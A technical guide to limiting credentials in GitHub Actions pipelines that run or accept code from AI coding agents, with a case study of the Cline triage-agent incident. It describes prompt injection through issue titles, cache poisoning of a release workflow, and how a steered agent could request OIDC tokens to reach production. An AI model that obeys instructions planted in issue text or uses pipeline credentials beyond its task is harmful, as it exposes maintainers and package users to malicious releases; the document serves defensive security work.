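# Securing CI/CD pipelines against AI coding agents: job-scoped credentials, publish rights and approved production releases

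## How a release pipeline holds credentials and what a coding agent changes

When a developer commits a code change to a shared repository, a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline automatically builds and tests the software and, if the tests pass, publishes and deploys it. Package registries and cloud providers require credentials, such as passwords or keys, before they accept a new version. The pipeline holds these credentials, so whoever controls it can change what users run. Coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands, now write much of the code that enters these pipelines and also run as steps inside them.

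### From commit to production

The example here is a public GitHub repository that ships a JavaScript package that other developers install and a web service that runs in the team's cloud account. It has five routine jobs. One uses an agent to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can file. The other four test proposed changes, build the software, publish the package and deploy the service.

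GitHub Actions is the pipeline service built into GitHub. A workflow is an automated process that a team describes in a file kept in the repository. An event starts the workflow, such as a push of new commits, a newly opened issue or a scheduled time. Each workflow contains one or more jobs, and each job is a series of steps that run in order on one machine, called the runner. A step either runs a script or calls an action, which is a reusable component that a third party may have written. Jobs run in parallel unless the file makes one wait for another, as a publish job must wait for the build. GitHub supplies fresh virtual machines as runners. Teams can also host their own, but they must then ensure that nothing survives from one run to the next.

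Each job starts on a clean machine, so pipelines use artifacts and caches to pass files between jobs. An artifact is a file that a job saves for a later job or for a person to look at, such as the built package or a test log. A cache holds files that rarely change, mostly downloaded dependencies, so that later runs don't have to download them again. A cache can outlive the run that wrote it, and any run that can read it restores its contents as they are. GitHub's *Dependency caching* advises teams to treat those files as untrusted. If an attacker alters a cached file, a more privileged job may later load and execute it, which is called cache poisoning.

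A secret is a stored value, usually a password, key or token, that the pipeline needs and outsiders must not see. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file names it. A team can store secrets for an organization, a repository or an environment, which is a named deployment target. The example repository has a staging environment, a copy of the web service where the team tries out builds, and a production environment, which serves real users. GitHub can withhold an environment's secrets from a job until a designated reviewer approves it. GitHub also redacts secrets in logs but doesn't guarantee that it will catch them all, because a program can transform a value before printing it. Apart from stored secrets, each job receives a token for the repository, the GITHUB_TOKEN, which may allow only reading or also writing.

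A change to the example repository begins as a pull request, a proposal to merge commits. The test job runs on it, a colleague reviews it and merges it into the default branch, and the build job turns the merged code into artifacts. The publish job uploads the package to npm, the public registry from which JavaScript tools download packages (PyPI is the equivalent for Python). The deploy job puts the service on staging and later moves the same build into production, a step called promotion.

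### Changing code, publishing and deploying

The powers to change code, publish a package and deploy a service are separate and differ in reach. A bad commit on a branch does no harm until something runs it. A bad package version goes to everyone who installs or updates the package, and withdrawing it does not remove it from machines that already have it. A bad deployment immediately affects the running service and often its data. A team could give each power to different people and different jobs, but on a small project one maintainer tends to hold all three on one laptop, and default pipeline settings have also combined them.

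By default, every user with write access to a GitHub repository can trigger its workflows, though GitHub (2026) has introduced rules to change this. In its 2026 security roadmap, GitHub also described secrets as scoped to the repository or organization, and announced that write access would no longer include permission to manage them. A pull request from a branch of the same repository runs with the usual secrets, as the runner vendor RunsOn explains in *pull_request vs pull_request_target in GitHub Actions*, and the workflow file for that run comes from the pull request. If an npm token is stored as a repository secret, someone who can push a branch can therefore propose a workflow that uses it, and the run can publish a package before any colleague has reviewed the change. Not every agent with write access can do this, because GitHub requires a separate permission to edit workflow files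 with some kinds of token.

The conversion can also happen without the attacker obtaining the registry credential. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) describes an attack on the Python package elementary-data in April 2026. A workflow pasted comment text into a shell script, and the attacker crafted a comment that ran there with a token that had write access to the code. The attacker used the token to add a malicious file and create a release tag. The project's own release pipeline then published the result to PyPI.

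### Where an agent meets the pipeline

Most developers use coding agents in a general agent session, where the agent has a shell and works on open-ended tasks, often on the developer's own computer. The agent can use whatever that shell can use, which may include the key for pushing code, a saved npm login and a cloud profile with rights over production. Many of these are standing credentials, which stay valid for days or longer and work wherever someone copies them. Permissions set in a workflow file do not limit these credentials, because the session runs outside the pipeline.

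An agent can also run as a pipeline job, like the issue triage in the example. For *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 13,392 workflows that call AI-assisted actions across 10,792 repositories. Anthropic's claude-code-action appeared in 5,212 of the workflows. Such an agent may inherit the job's files, the permissions of its token and any outside credentials the workflow passes in.

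The pipeline also executes code that an agent wrote earlier, even if no model is running at the time. The test job runs the agent's tests, the build job runs its build scripts, and installing a dependency it added may run code from that dependency. If the agent pushed to a branch of the repository, its pull request gets the same secrets as a colleague's would. RunsOn notes that since June 2026, when a workflow opens a pull request with its own GITHUB_TOKEN, GitHub holds the resulting runs until someone with write access approves them. That rule does not catch an agent that pushes under a developer's login, because its pushes look like the developer's.

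Harm can arise in ways that need different defences. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. It works because the model receives the maintainers' instructions and the outsider's text together, with no enforced boundary between them. Wang and colleagues traced two ways this can cause damage. The agent may use its own tools to carry out instructions in the issue text. Or it may only return an answer that a later script relies on. For example, if the triage agent returns a list of labels and the next step acts on that list, an outsider who influences the list also influences what the script does.

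Their analysis tool, which follows outsiders' text through workflow files, flagged 519 cases. The researchers confirmed 496 as exploitable, a little under 4% of the workflows, though a tool of this kind can miss paths. The damage from each case depends on what the hijacked agent's job can access. An agent that can only set labels will mislabel issues, but one that can reach a release token could do much more harm. Only 21 of the 1,033 AI-assisted actions they examined offered an explicit control over who could start the agent. The researchers did not count a line in the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions as protection, because that line is part of the text the attacker is trying to override.

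An agent can also make mistakes while using a valid credential on a task its own user set. It might confuse production with staging, or delete data it judged to be unused. Filtering inputs would not prevent these errors, because no hostile text is involved.

In the remaining case, somebody steals a credential from the agent's environment and uses it elsewhere. GitHub says recent attacks on open-source software follow this pattern, with attackers stealing secrets from workflows, publishing malicious packages from their own machines, and using the stolen secrets to get into more projects. Malicious releases of the Python packages LiteLLM and Telnyx followed this pattern in March 2026. Fiedler and Larson report that an API token had leaked through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner.

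Short-lived credentials help a great deal against theft, because a thief can't use a token after it expires. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) summarises GitHub's advice that removing long-lived credentials from the pipeline is the single most effective step against credential theft. Expiry helps much less when an agent is steered or makes a mistake, because the agent acts while its credential is still valid. The useful limits in those cases are on what the credential permits and which actions need a person's approval.

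### Which event started the run

Whether an outsider can reach a job's credentials depends heavily on the event that started the job. Outsiders contribute by opening a pull request from a fork, their own copy of the repository, and this ordinarily triggers the pull_request event. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the run takes even its workflow file from the proposed change, so the outsider may have written all of it. GitHub therefore issues a read-only token and withholds all other secrets, which leaves the outsider's code very little to steal when it runs. By default, GitHub also waits for a maintainer's approval before running the job if the contributor is new.

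Unlike pull_request, the pull_request_target trigger takes the workflow file from the repository's default branch, which outsiders cannot edit. Because that file is trusted, the job gets the repository's secrets and, typically, a token that can write. GitHub built the trigger for chores such as labelling pull requests from forks. It becomes dangerous when a maintainer wants to test an outside contribution with a secret available, perhaps to reach a private registry, and adds a line that fetches the contributor's code. Fetching the code is harmless, but when the next step builds or tests it, the contributor's commands run with access to the repository's secrets and token. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". The unsafe workflow file is only one line away from the safe one, and Fiedler and Larson, who look after security at PyPI and the Python Software Foundation, insist that the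 maintainers caught out by such triggers were not careless.

GitHub tightened these defaults during 2026. In June, its standard checkout action stopped fetching code from forks in pull_request_target runs unless the workflow explicitly opts out. Runs that an outsider can start also lost write access to the default branch's cache that month, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). Release jobs later load files from that cache. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) then set December 2 as the date for blocking the trigger in all public repositories, a month later than first planned and after two trial enforcements of two hours each. Administrators can still allow the trigger by policy, and it remains available in private repositories.

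None of this removes the general problem. A workflow that starts on a comment also runs with the repository's token and secrets, and GitHub (2026) states that the new checkout rule does not cover it. An agent makes such triggers harder to use safely. The established advice for privileged runs is to treat an outsider's contribution as data, which the workflow may read but never execute. A conventional labelling script can follow that advice because text in an issue cannot give the script new instructions. An agent, however, can follow instructions in the text it reads. The triage workflow in the example may never fetch an outsider's code, and so contain no pwn request, but still pass an outsider's text to an agent that can act on it. The block on pull_request_target does not apply to this workflow because it starts when someone opens an issue.

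### What each of the five jobs needs

The example repository can do all its work with the credentials below.

| Job | What starts it | Credentials it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent issue triage | Anyone opening an issue | A key for the model provider; a repository token that can read code and label issues |
| Test | Anyone opening a pull request | A repository token that can read code |
| Build | A merge into the default branch | A repository token that can read code |
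| Publish | A maintainer's decision to release | The right to publish this one npm package |
| Deploy | A finished build, and for production a person's approval | A cloud credential for staging and a separate one for production |

The triage job needs the least authority over what users run, but it is also the job where an agent reads text from strangers. Its model key is still worth protecting because a thief could use it to run up the team's bill. The test job gets no stored secret because it runs code that nobody has reviewed. If some tests need a secret, RunsOn recommends running them only after a maintainer has looked at the code, for instance after the merge.

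The build job holds no secret either, but the publish and deploy jobs pass on whatever it produces, so an altered dependency that gets into the build reaches npm and production under valid credentials. The publish job can use an npm token that the team stores as a secret, or it can exchange an OIDC token for access. An OIDC token is a short-lived, signed statement of which workflow is running. The deploy job runs once for each environment, and keeping the staging and production cloud credentials separate prevents a mistake on staging from affecting production.

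A developer's agent session runs outside the five jobs. It needs permission to push a branch and open a pull request to propose code. If the developer's npm login and cloud profile are available in the same shell, the session can also publish and deploy, even if the team has carefully divided credentials among the jobs.

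## How GitHub Actions limits credentials to one job

GitHub Actions can issue two credentials that belong to a single job. The GITHUB_TOKEN gives access to the repository, and an OIDC token can be exchanged for access to a cloud provider or a package registry. A team that uses both needs to store very few passwords or keys for its pipeline. But the team must set the limits on these credentials, and loose settings can let an issue-triage job deploy.

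### The repository token

GitHub creates a new GITHUB_TOKEN before each job begins. It issues the token through an app that it installs on the repository when the team turns on Actions, so the token works only in that repository. The token expires when the job finishes. On GitHub's own runners, a job and its token can last at most six hours. A job on a self-hosted runner can last five days, but GitHub will refresh its token for only 24 hours and suggests a personal access token for longer jobs. A personal access token is a standing credential tied to somebody's account, so using one gives up much of the protection.

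Most events that a job causes with its GITHUB_TOKEN do not start further workflows. For example, if the job pushes a commit, the workflows that normally run on a push do not run. GitHub makes an exception for workflow_dispatch and repository_dispatch, two events that start a workflow on request. Many teams use workflow_dispatch to start releases. In their repositories, a job whose token has the `actions: write` permission can start a release without holding a registry credential.

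*Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) recounts that every early workflow received a token that could read and write almost everything in the repository. Workflows could also approve pull requests, which satisfied rules requiring approval before a merge. GitHub added the `permissions` key in 2021 and made the default token read-only for new organizations and repositories in February 2023. Older ones keep the permissive default until somebody changes the setting, so the same workflow file can get a read-only token in one repository and a read-write token in another.

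### Permissions for the five jobs

A team can avoid depending on the default by writing a `permissions` block. At the top of a workflow file, the block applies to every job in the file. Inside a job, it replaces the top-level block for that job. Once a block lists any permission, GitHub sets the ones it leaves out to none. The safest pattern is an empty block at the top, with each job adding back what it needs. For the example repository, which will be called `acme/shop` here, the relevant lines are these:

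```yaml
# triage.yml: starts when anyone opens an issue
permissions: {}
jobs:
  triage:
    permissions:
      contents: read
      issues: write

# test.yml: starts on a pull request
permissions: {}
jobs:
  test:
    permissions:
      contents: read

# release.yml: starts on a merge into main
permissions: {}
jobs:
  build:
    permissions:
      contents: read
  publish:
    needs: build
    environment: npm          # waits for a maintainer
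    permissions:
      id-token: write
  deploy:
    needs: build
    environment: production   # a similar job uses staging
    permissions:
      id-token: write
```

`id-token: write` lets a job request an OIDC token but doesn't let it write to anything. The publish and deploy jobs have no access to the repository's code because they work on the artifacts the build job saved. The triage job can't push code or request an OIDC token, so an outsider who steers its agent can't make it do either.

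The permissions are fairly coarse. The triage job only needs to set labels, but the narrowest permission that allows this is `issues: write`, which also lets the agent post comments, rewrite issues and close them. Malicious instructions in an issue could make the agent close every open bug report. GitHub does sometimes add finer permissions. In September 2026 it added `vulnerability-alerts`, which lets a team give a workflow read-only access to alerts about vulnerable dependencies (GitHub, 2026).

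### What the permissions block does not limit

Because a run generally uses its own branch's copy of the workflow file, someone who can push a changed file can write a `permissions` block that grants more access. The block therefore protects against hijacked code inside a workflow the team wrote, but not against a person or agent who can write new workflows. GitHub describes recent attacks in which intruders used compromised GitHub credentials to push malicious workflows, which then stole the pipeline's other credentials.

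The block also has no effect on the cache, because access to the cache depends on a separate token. Houwing credits the security researcher Adnan Khan with showing in 2024 that a workflow with a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN and no secrets could still attack a release workflow by poisoning the cache. Attackers used the technique that December against Ultralytics, a computer vision library. They used a pull request with a malicious branch name to run code in a build and alter the cache. The project's release workflow then restored the altered files and built two releases containing a cryptocurrency miner. The attackers uploaded two more with a PyPI token that nobody had revoked.

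At that time, GitHub gave every workflow event a token with write access to the cache. Since the June 2026 change, the triage job can read the default branch's cache but not alter it, because outsiders can start that job. The test job can still write to a cache, but when it runs for a pull request, GitHub keeps that cache separate from the one that release jobs load.

Pushes and scheduled runs kept full write access to the cache, since some runs have to fill it. A malicious dependency that is merged and runs in the build job can still leave altered files there for a later release. By mid-September 2026 GitHub had also added a `cache-mode` setting that lets a team restrict cache access for one workflow or job. A publish job that only uploads a finished package doesn't need the cache.

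### Exchanging an OIDC token for cloud access

The GITHUB_TOKEN is of no use for deploying the web service, because the team's cloud provider does not accept it. Teams used to solve this by storing a cloud key as a secret. Since 2021 they have been able to use OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard with which one service can vouch for an identity to another. The exchange, which GitHub's *About security hardening with OpenID Connect* sets out, works as follows:

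1. The deploy job requests a token from GitHub's OIDC service, which it can do only with the `id-token: write` permission.
2. GitHub returns a signed token made for that job. The token contains claims, which are named facts about the run, such as its repository, branch, workflow file, triggering event and environment.
3. The job sends the token to the cloud provider and asks for a role, a set of permissions in the cloud account that an approved caller can take on for a limited time.
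4. The provider checks GitHub's signature and the expiry time, then compares the claims with the role's trust policy, a list of conditions that the team wrote beforehand.
5. If the claims meet the conditions, the provider returns temporary credentials for the role.

The temporary credentials can remain valid after the job ends. Amazon Web Services (AWS) issues them for an hour by default, even if the deployment takes five minutes. An attacker who copies them can use them from another machine for the rest of that hour, whereas a stored cloud key might work for years.

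Trust policies usually check two claims. The audience is the service for which the token is meant. The subject is a string that GitHub assembles from facts about the job, and it does most of the work of telling one job from another. According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, a job that names an environment gets a subject with that environment in it. Otherwise, a run started by a pull request gets the words `pull_request`, and other runs get their branch or tag. If all five jobs were able to request a token, their subjects would be:

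| Job | Subject in its OIDC token |
|---|---|
| Agent issue triage | `repo:acme/shop:ref:refs/heads/main` |
| Test | `repo:acme/shop:pull_request` |
| Build | `repo:acme/shop:ref:refs/heads/main` |
| Publish | `repo:acme/shop:environment:npm` |
| Deploy | `repo:acme/shop:environment:production` |

The triage and build jobs have identical subjects because both run on the default branch, the triage job when someone opens an issue and the build job after a merge. The subject does not identify who opened the issue.

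These subjects identify a repository only by name. If the acme organization gave up its name on GitHub, someone else could register it, create a repository called shop and obtain tokens with the same subjects. GitHub therefore adds permanent ID numbers for the owner and the repository to the subjects of all repositories created, renamed or transferred after July 15, 2026. Other repositories keep the name-only format unless the team opts in, in which case it must update its trust policies to match.

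### A trust policy, and how a wildcard breaks it

On AWS, a trust policy first names the service whose tokens the role accepts, in this case GitHub's OIDC service, and then sets conditions on those tokens. For the production deploy role, the conditions could look like this:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:acme/shop:environment:production",
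    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
  }
}
```

Accepting GitHub's tokens without any conditions would be dangerous because the same service signs tokens for every repository on GitHub, including an attacker's. GitHub therefore tells teams to define at least one condition. The conditions here require that the token's subject exactly matches the production deploy job's and that the token is meant for AWS. The staging role has a similar policy, with a subject ending in `environment:staging`. A separate policy on each role sets what the job can do once it has access.

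Exact matches are a nuisance while a team is setting up its pipeline, since a small change to the workflow can change the subject and make the deployment fail. The team can avoid these failures by replacing the last part of the subject with a wildcard, `repo:acme/shop:*`, and switching the condition from `StringEquals` to `StringLike`, which accepts wildcards. However, all five subjects in the table match the new condition.

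At first the triage job can't exploit this, because it lacks `id-token: write`. Suppose the team then moves the triage agent to a model hosted in its own AWS account and gives the job `id-token: write` so that it can log in to the model service without a stored key, which is good practice. If the agent has a shell, it can now request an OIDC token and present it for any role in the account. When it requests the production deploy role, AWS checks that the token's subject begins with `repo:acme/shop:` and issues the credentials. A stranger who can steer the agent through an issue can therefore reach production without stealing a stored secret.

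A wildcard could also give a coding agent access before anyone reviews its changes. By default, GitHub doesn't let runs from forks request OIDC tokens, but runs for pull requests from the repository's own branches can request them. An agent that can push workflow files could add `id-token: write` to the test job, and that job's token would match the wildcard.

Restricting the role to the main branch would stop that pull request but not the triage job. Without an environment, the deploy job's subject would end in `ref:refs/heads/main`, as the triage job's does, so the policy above specifies the environment. The team's workflow file puts the deploy job in the production environment and gives the triage job no environment. An outsider's issue can change what the agent does but not the job's environment.

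The environment also needs its own rules. Any workflow file can name production, including one an agent has just written on a new branch, and the resulting subject does not include the branch. The team must therefore configure the environment to accept jobs from main only. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) describes a change in how this rule applies to pull requests. GitHub used to check the rule against the pull request's source branch, whose name the contributor chooses, but now checks it against the reference on which the run executes. For an ordinary pull request, that is a temporary merge reference, which fails a main-only rule. A pull_request_target run executes on the default branch and passes, so the branch rule would not stop a badly written workflow of that kind that names production, though a required reviewer could.

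Larger organizations can narrow the condition further by writing the deployment steps once in a reusable workflow, a file that other workflows call, and having GitHub include that file's path in the subject. The cloud provider can then refuse every job that does not deploy through the approved file. GitHub advises teams to add the matching cloud condition before they change the subject format, because the provider might otherwise reject the new tokens. Package registries accept OIDC tokens in a similar way, but use a named workflow instead of a cloud role.

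### Repository, organization and environment secrets

Some services don't accept OIDC tokens, so most pipelines still have a few stored secrets. In the example, the triage agent's model key may be one of them. The level at which the team stores a secret determines how easily someone who can push a branch can obtain it.

| Stored for | Jobs that can use it | What someone needs in order to take it |
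|---|---|---|
| An organization | Any job in the repositories that the organization selects | Permission to push a workflow file in any one of them |
| A repository | Any job in that repository, apart from ordinary runs on forks' pull requests | Permission to push a workflow file there |
| An environment | A job that names the environment and meets its rules | A way past the branch rule or the reviewer |

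An organization secret lets a team replace a key once for fifty repositories, but carelessness in any one of them can expose the key. A repository secret limits the damage to one repository but does not separate that repository's jobs from each other.

Environment secrets separate the jobs only if the environment has rules. They can also protect jobs that must run unattended. For example, the team could create an environment for triage, store the model key in it and accept jobs only from main. Triage would still start automatically whenever someone opens an issue. A workflow on another branch could not get the key, but the agent in the triage job still could.

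Teams can sometimes run an agent without storing a key for it. In the summer of 2026, GitHub began letting teams run its own agent, Copilot CLI, in a workflow with the built-in GITHUB_TOKEN. Before that, teams had to create and store a personal access token for the agent. With the built-in token, the agent's access to its model ends when the job ends.

### What GitHub planned in March 2026 and what it has released

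Teams get this protection today by correctly combining environments, branch rules and trust policies. In March 2026, GitHub published a plan to build more of it into the platform, with most of the controls for workflows and secrets due for general release after about six months.

| Planned control | Target for general release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on who and what may start a workflow | September 2026 | Preview on June 18, general release on September 17 |
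| Locked versions of third-party actions | September 2026 | General release on October 28 |
| Secrets tied to a branch, environment or workflow | September 2026 | No release announced |
| Separate permission to manage secrets | June to September 2026 | No release announced |

GitHub calls the first of these "workflow execution protections". Administrators list who may start workflows and which events may trigger them, and GitHub checks the list before a run begins. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* explains that actor rules can name individual users, repository roles, apps and GitHub's own Copilot agent. Event rules can, for example, allow pull_request but prohibit pull_request_target. The default block on pull_request_target is an event rule, and administrators can exempt a single workflow file from it.

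The version released in September can apply a rule to one workflow file, which the preview could not. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) gives the example of a team that lets only a named group start its deployment workflow but lets any contributor run its tests. In the example repository, a coding agent with its own account could then push branches and have its changes tested, but it couldn't start release.yml. Administrators can also test a rule in evaluate mode, in which GitHub records the runs it would have blocked but lets them proceed. Smith notes that GitHub's documentation lists this mode as an Enterprise Cloud feature.

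This separation is useful for agents but has gaps. GitHub checks the account that started the run, so an agent working under a maintainer's login can start whatever the maintainer can. A rule that covers only release.yml does not apply to a new workflow file with another name, so the production environment still needs its branch rule. The triage workflow has to stay open to everyone because it handles issues from strangers. Once the triage job is running, these rules don't control what its agent does.

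GitHub plans two secrets features that it has not yet released. With scoped secrets, a team could tie its npm token to release.yml, and GitHub would withhold the token from a modified or unexpected workflow. Teams often pass all of a workflow's secrets to a reusable workflow it calls, which spreads the secrets widely. Scoped secrets would let a team attach a secret directly to the trusted reusable workflow, so callers would not have to pass it.

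Write access to a repository has included the right to add, replace and delete secrets. Under the plan, a separate permission would limit that right to administrators and people with a dedicated role. An agent with write access could then still push branches but could not swap a deployment key. GitHub already lets organizations on Enterprise Cloud use custom roles to let chosen members manage Actions secrets, but this does not take the right away from anyone with write access. Until the new permission arrives, the nearest substitutes are environment secrets with strict rules, or OIDC with no stored secret.

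### GitLab's version

GitLab also gives each job a token that stops working when the job ends. The main difference from GitHub Actions is that GitLab's token acts with the rights of the user who started the pipeline, so a job started by an administrator may be able to do more than the same job started by a junior developer. Each project also keeps a list of the other projects whose job tokens it will accept.

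GitLab also supports the OIDC exchange. Each job's definition in the pipeline file lists the tokens it needs and the audience for each. A token's default subject contains the project and the branch or tag but not the environment, which is a separate claim. A cloud policy that checks only the default subject therefore can't distinguish a deploy job from any other job on the same branch. For stored secrets, GitLab supplies protected variables only to pipelines on protected branches and tags. A team can also limit a variable to one environment.

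### All the code in a job shares its credentials

Every control so far applies at the boundary of a job, and no comparable boundary separates the steps inside it. The steps run on the same machine, usually under the same user account, and any of them can use the job's GITHUB_TOKEN. If the job has `id-token: write`, any step can also request an OIDC token. A job is therefore a single trust domain, where a credential given to one part is available to all the code that runs there, whether that code comes from the team, a third-party action, a dependency's install script or an agent.

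A workflow file can pass a secret to one step and not to the others. This prevents accidents, such as a test script printing its whole environment to the log, but it does not stop hostile code in another step from getting the secret. The runner program keeps the job's secrets in memory so that it can redact them from the log, and on GitHub's machines any step can obtain administrator rights and read that memory. Redaction does not stop the code from sending a secret over the network.

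The attack on Trivy, the security scanner behind the LiteLLM theft, exploited this on a large scale. *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) describes how the attackers took a token from a badly configured pull_request_target workflow in February 2026. On March 19 they used their access to move most of the version tags of Trivy's GitHub action to malicious commits. Pipelines that referred to the action by its tag ran the new code the next time they started. The code searched the runner's memory for secrets that GitHub hides in logs, and the disk for cloud and login keys. Researchers later estimated that it had exposed hundreds of thousands of credentials. The compromised scanner could steal a deployment key from any job that gave it access to one.

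In October, GitHub (2026) released lockfiles that address how the code got in. A team records the exact commit of each action it uses, and of the actions that those call in turn. GitHub then runs the recorded commits even if someone later moves the tags. A pipeline with a lockfile from before March 19 would have kept running the old, clean version of the Trivy action. Lockfiles for actions do not cover the packages that a build installs, which need their own lockfile. They also do not limit the commands that an agent composes while the job is running.

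GitHub's March plan also includes a firewall for its runners, with a preview due between September and December 2026. The firewall would block connections to destinations the team had not approved. It would sit outside the runner's virtual machine, so code with administrator rights on the runner couldn't switch it off. Blocking these connections would make it harder to send a stolen credential elsewhere. But a deploy job must reach the cloud provider, so hostile code could still misuse the credential from within the job.

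Short lifetimes don't prevent that either. It helps to keep other code out of the jobs that hold powerful credentials. In the example repository, the build job installs hundreds of dependencies and has no secrets. The publish job downloads the finished package and uploads it to npm, and it should not install or test anything. Merging the two jobs to save time would give every dependency's install script the right to publish.

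An agent needs the same separation because nobody can know in advance which commands it will run. The team could split triage into two jobs. In the first, the agent reads the issue with a token that can't write, and saves its suggested labels as an artifact. In the second, a short script with `issues: write` applies only the suggestions that appear on a fixed list. A hostile issue could still end up with the wrong labels, but the agent would no longer hold a token that can close other people's bug reports.

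## Cline and Codex: issue-sorting agents that opened a path to release credentials

Cline, an AI coding tool, and OpenAI's Codex both used an agent to sort issues in a public repository, as the example team does. Neither agent held a credential that could publish software. In Cline's repository, an outsider could still reach the project's publishing tokens, starting from an issue title, and in February 2026 somebody used one of those tokens to release an unauthorized version. Researchers described a similar path in OpenAI's repository in November 2026 but did not use it to publish software. Both paths led from the issue-sorting job to a job with more access through the repository's shared cache.

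### Cline's triage agent

Developers install Cline as an extension to an editor such as VS Code, or as a command-line program (CLI) from npm. The extension had passed five million installs. On December 21, 2025, the maintainers added a workflow that ran Anthropic's claude-code-action on each new issue, to give people a first response and save the team some work.

The action has a setting that controls whether people without write access can start the agent, and Cline set it to accept everyone. A triage agent for a public project almost has to, since most people who report bugs are outsiders. But Cline also let the agent run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages, and the workflow copied each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt. Anyone with a GitHub account could write a title that the model might take as an instruction and carry out on the runner. Cline's *Post-mortem*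 (2026) describes this as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

Adnan Khan, who had shown in 2024 how to attack a release workflow through its cache, found the flaw in late December. For *Clinejection* (2026), he tested it on a copy of the repository, using his own model key and an almost unchanged workflow file. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, followed the planted instruction to install a package in every attempt. The package's install script would run before the model could inspect it, so even a model good at spotting malicious code would not have caught it.

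The first boundary to fail was between the maintainers' instructions and a stranger's text, which no current agent can enforce reliably. The second was the agent's tool list, which Cline controlled. Because the list included a shell, a misled model could run whatever commands the stranger wanted.

### Why read-only access did not contain the agent

Cline had limited the triage job's GITHUB_TOKEN to reading code and editing issues, the same permissions as the example triage job. The only stored secret in the job was the key for Anthropic's models. Judging by the workflow file, an intruder could have vandalized the issue tracker and run up a bill for model use, but could not have pushed code. Cline later checked every commit made to its main branch during the period of exposure and found no unauthorized ones.

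The limit did not cover the cache. The triage workflow and the nightly release workflow, which published a new build at about 2 a.m. UTC, both ran on the default branch. All workflows on that branch shared one cache, and at that time every run could write to it, even if the workflow file never mentioned caching. When GitHub later asked developers how to isolate the cache better, it listed agent-driven workflows that may execute untrusted input among those with write access.

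To save time, Cline's nightly workflow loaded its dependencies from the cache. It looked them up by a name that included a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the project's lockfile, which lists the exact version of each dependency. A comment in the workflow said it would reuse the stored files only if the lockfile matched exactly, but this check didn't verify the files themselves. The lockfile was public, so an outsider could work out the name and store different files under it.

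The next nightly run would then load those files and run the attacker's code in a job that held the publishing tokens. Cache poisoning works even if the triage job's token has no authority over releases, because the release job fetches the altered files itself and runs them with its own credentials.

Replacing a cache entry used to be slow. GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing entry, and deleting one requires a permission that the triage job lacked, so an attacker had to wait for GitHub to remove the genuine entry. When a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, GitHub removes the least recently used entries first, and it used to do this once a day. On November 20, 2025, a month before Cline added its agent, GitHub began removing entries as soon as the cache exceeded the limit. Khan found that an attacker could now force out the genuine entries and replace them within minutes, in a single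 run.

### Why a nightly token was as powerful as a production one

A nightly build is for people who want to try unfinished features, while a production release goes to everyone. Cline's production release workflow loaded nothing from the cache, and a maintainer had to approve production releases. The nightly workflow ran unattended. If the nightly tokens had worked only for nightly builds, an intruder could have harmed only the people who had chosen to test them.

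Tokens from the nightly job could also publish production releases on all three registries Cline used. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute editor extensions, tie each token to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and production extensions. npm can tie a token to a single package, but Cline released nightly and production builds of its CLI under the same package name.

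Even if Cline had stored its nightly and production tokens in separate environments, with strict rules on the production token, a thief could still have used the nightly token to publish a production release. The approval rule controlled who could run Cline's production workflow, but someone with a stolen token could publish from any computer without running a workflow.

Khan recommended that Cline publish nightly builds under separate names, through a separate publisher account whose credentials have no rights over the production packages. An attacker who got into the nightly job could then have released only a bad nightly build.

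### The failed rotation and the release of February 17

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He tried again on January 8, January 18 and February 7, once with a direct message to Cline's chief executive, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began rotating its credentials (issuing new ones and revoking the old).

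The rotation worked for the two extension registries, but for npm, Cline deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The team then checked npm's token page for the organization, which listed no active tokens even though the exposed one was still valid.

Cline had a second chance to notice the problem after Khan received an anonymous email on February 10 from someone who claimed to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and the company replied the next day that it had revoked all its publishing tokens. It had also audited its past releases, including 41 versions on npm, and found none that it had not authorized. The audit was accurate but could not rule out a stolen token, because a stolen token leaves no trace among the releases until someone publishes with it.

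At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, an intruder used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of the CLI. It was the same as the previous version except for an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later, at 11:23 a.m., and deprecated the bad one at 11:30. It also revoked the right token. Upgrading Cline did not remove OpenClaw, so users had to uninstall it themselves. The intruder could have used the same token to ship malware to everyone who installed or updated the CLI in those hours.

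Nobody has publicly identified the intruder or proved how the token leaked. Khan found several nightly runs between January 31 and February 3 that had failed in a distinctive way he associates with a cache-poisoning tool he had released. He considered the triage agent the most obvious entry point but did not claim to know that the intruder had used it. In an update that the AI Incident Database quotes, he clarified that he had tested only on his own copy of Cline's repository.

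Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) treats the release as an attack that used the flaw eight days after its disclosure. But by February 17 Cline had removed the agent and stopped its publishing workflows from using the cache, so the intruder most likely used a token stolen before those changes. The suspicious runs began 30 days after Khan's first report. A quick reply to that report in January might have prevented the theft, and rotating the token correctly on February 9 would have made the stolen copy useless.

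### What Cline changed

Cline removed the triage agent instead of repairing it. It says any future automation of this kind will have read-only tasks and no shell. It also removed caching from every workflow that handles publishing credentials.

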